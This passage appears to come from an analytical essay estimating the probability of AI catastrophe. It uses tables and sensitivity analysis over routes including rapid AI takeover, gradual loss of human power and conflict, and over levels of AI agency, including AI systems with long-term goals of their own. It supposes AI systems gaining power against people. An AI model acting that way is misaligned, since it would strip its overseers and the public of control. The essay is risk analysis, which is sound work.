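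Forecasts also differ. In August 2025, the median expert in one survey gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and neither event is fast gain as defined here.

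Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from Anthropic's reports on its own systems, including the fourfold productivity gain and the share of code. If the company overrates its models' usefulness, these figures could all be too high. The illustrative 0.5 for fast gain therefore has much less evidence behind it than a high probability of agency does.

### Premises that hold in degrees

Katja Grace has suggested, as a weak guess, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. If there is some pressure to build agents, they expect extremely agentic systems, and if there is a feedback loop, they expect an extremely strong one. Her objection applies to a model in which agency and fast gain are each either true or false.

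The model can allow for this by giving a premise more levels. Suppose we split agency in two, with a 0.4 chance of agents that pursue only the tasks people give them and a 0.4 chance of agents with long-term goals of their own. The chance of no agency stays at 0.2. Each pair of figures in the table lists the low-risk view first and the high-risk view second.

| Level of agency | Probability | Rapid takeover | Gradual loss of power | Conflict | Chance of catastrophe at this level |
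|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| Assigned tasks only | 0.4 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.20 | 8.2% / 58.7% |
| Long-term goals of their own | 0.4 | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.60 | 31.1% / 89.7% |

Rapid takeover and conflict still require fast capability gain, which has a probability of 0.5 at both levels of agency. The figures for each route average to its figure in the original estimate, so any change in the totals comes from the extra level of agency. The totals fall slightly, from 16.4% to 16.0% and from 61.6% to 59.6%, because the routes overlap more. Stronger agency makes all three agent routes more likely at once, as a larger flood did for the footbridge.

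Grace's objection matters more when new evidence arrives. Suppose both people conclude from the time horizons and the Hugging Face attack that AI systems certainly have some agency, but that this agency is more likely to be limited to assigned tasks. They then give the three levels probabilities of 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The high-risk total rises from 59.6% to 68.0%, but the low-risk total falls from 16.0% to 15.1%.

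The same evidence moves their totals in opposite directions because they disagree about how dangerous it is to have agents that pursue only assigned tasks. The evidence rules out "no agency" but also makes long-term goals less likely. The high-risk person thinks task-only agents are dangerous enough that the first change outweighs the second, so the total rises. The low-risk person thinks these agents are fairly safe, so her total falls. In the model with only two levels, confirming agency could only have raised both totals. Grace is therefore right that a yes-or-no premise can mislead, and it is most likely to do so when evidence confirms a weak version of the premise.

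Speed can also have a middle level. The Decoder describes three futures sketched by Anthropic: progress stalls, AI makes research much more efficient while people still direct it, or AI systems improve themselves without people. Suppose these have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% if AI systems have agency, and that the chance of misuse in the middle future is 0.02. If rapid takeover and conflict are half as likely in the middle future as in the last one, the totals are 16.5% and 62.8%, almost the same as before. If they are a tenth as likely, the totals fall to 13.8% and 57.0%. If they are nine-tenths as likely, the totals rise to 19.2% and 67.3%. An analyst who adds a middle level therefore has to estimate how dangerous it is as well as how probable it is.

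### How sensitive the totals are

The final table shows the effect of changing one part of the original two-level estimate at a time. In the high-risk view, halving the probability of rapid takeover lowers the total by only 3 percentage points, because gradual loss of power would often cause a catastrophe anyway. Halving the probability of gradual loss of power lowers the total by 14 points, because it can cause a catastrophe without fast capability gain. The chance of fast capability gain without agency hardly affects the total in either view.

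The last row allows for a shared premise that the estimate leaves out. All three agent routes assume that people fail to give AI systems the goals they intended, so the routes may not be independent even when agency and fast gain are known. The row shows the result if the routes overlap as much as possible within each combination, so that a less likely agent route succeeds only when a more likely one does.

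| Change to the estimate | Low-risk view | High-risk view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 61.6% |
| Agency has a probability of 0.6 | 12.7% | 46.6% |
| Agency has a probability of 0.95 | 19.3% | 72.9% |
| Fast gain has a probability of 0.2 with agency | 12.0% | 53.8% |
| Fast gain has a probability of 0.8 with agency | 20.9% | 69.5% |
| Fast gain has a probability of 0.5 without agency | 16.6% | 61.8% |
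| Fast gain has a probability of 0.44 with or without agency | 15.6% | 60.2% |
| Rapid takeover is half as likely | 14.0% | 58.4% |
| Gradual loss of power is half as likely | 12.9% | 47.7% |
| Conflict is half as likely | 15.7% | 60.7% |
| All three agent routes are half as likely | 9.4% | 38.4% |
| Misuse is twice as likely | 18.0% | 62.2% |
| The agent routes overlap as much as possible | 11.7% | 52.8% |
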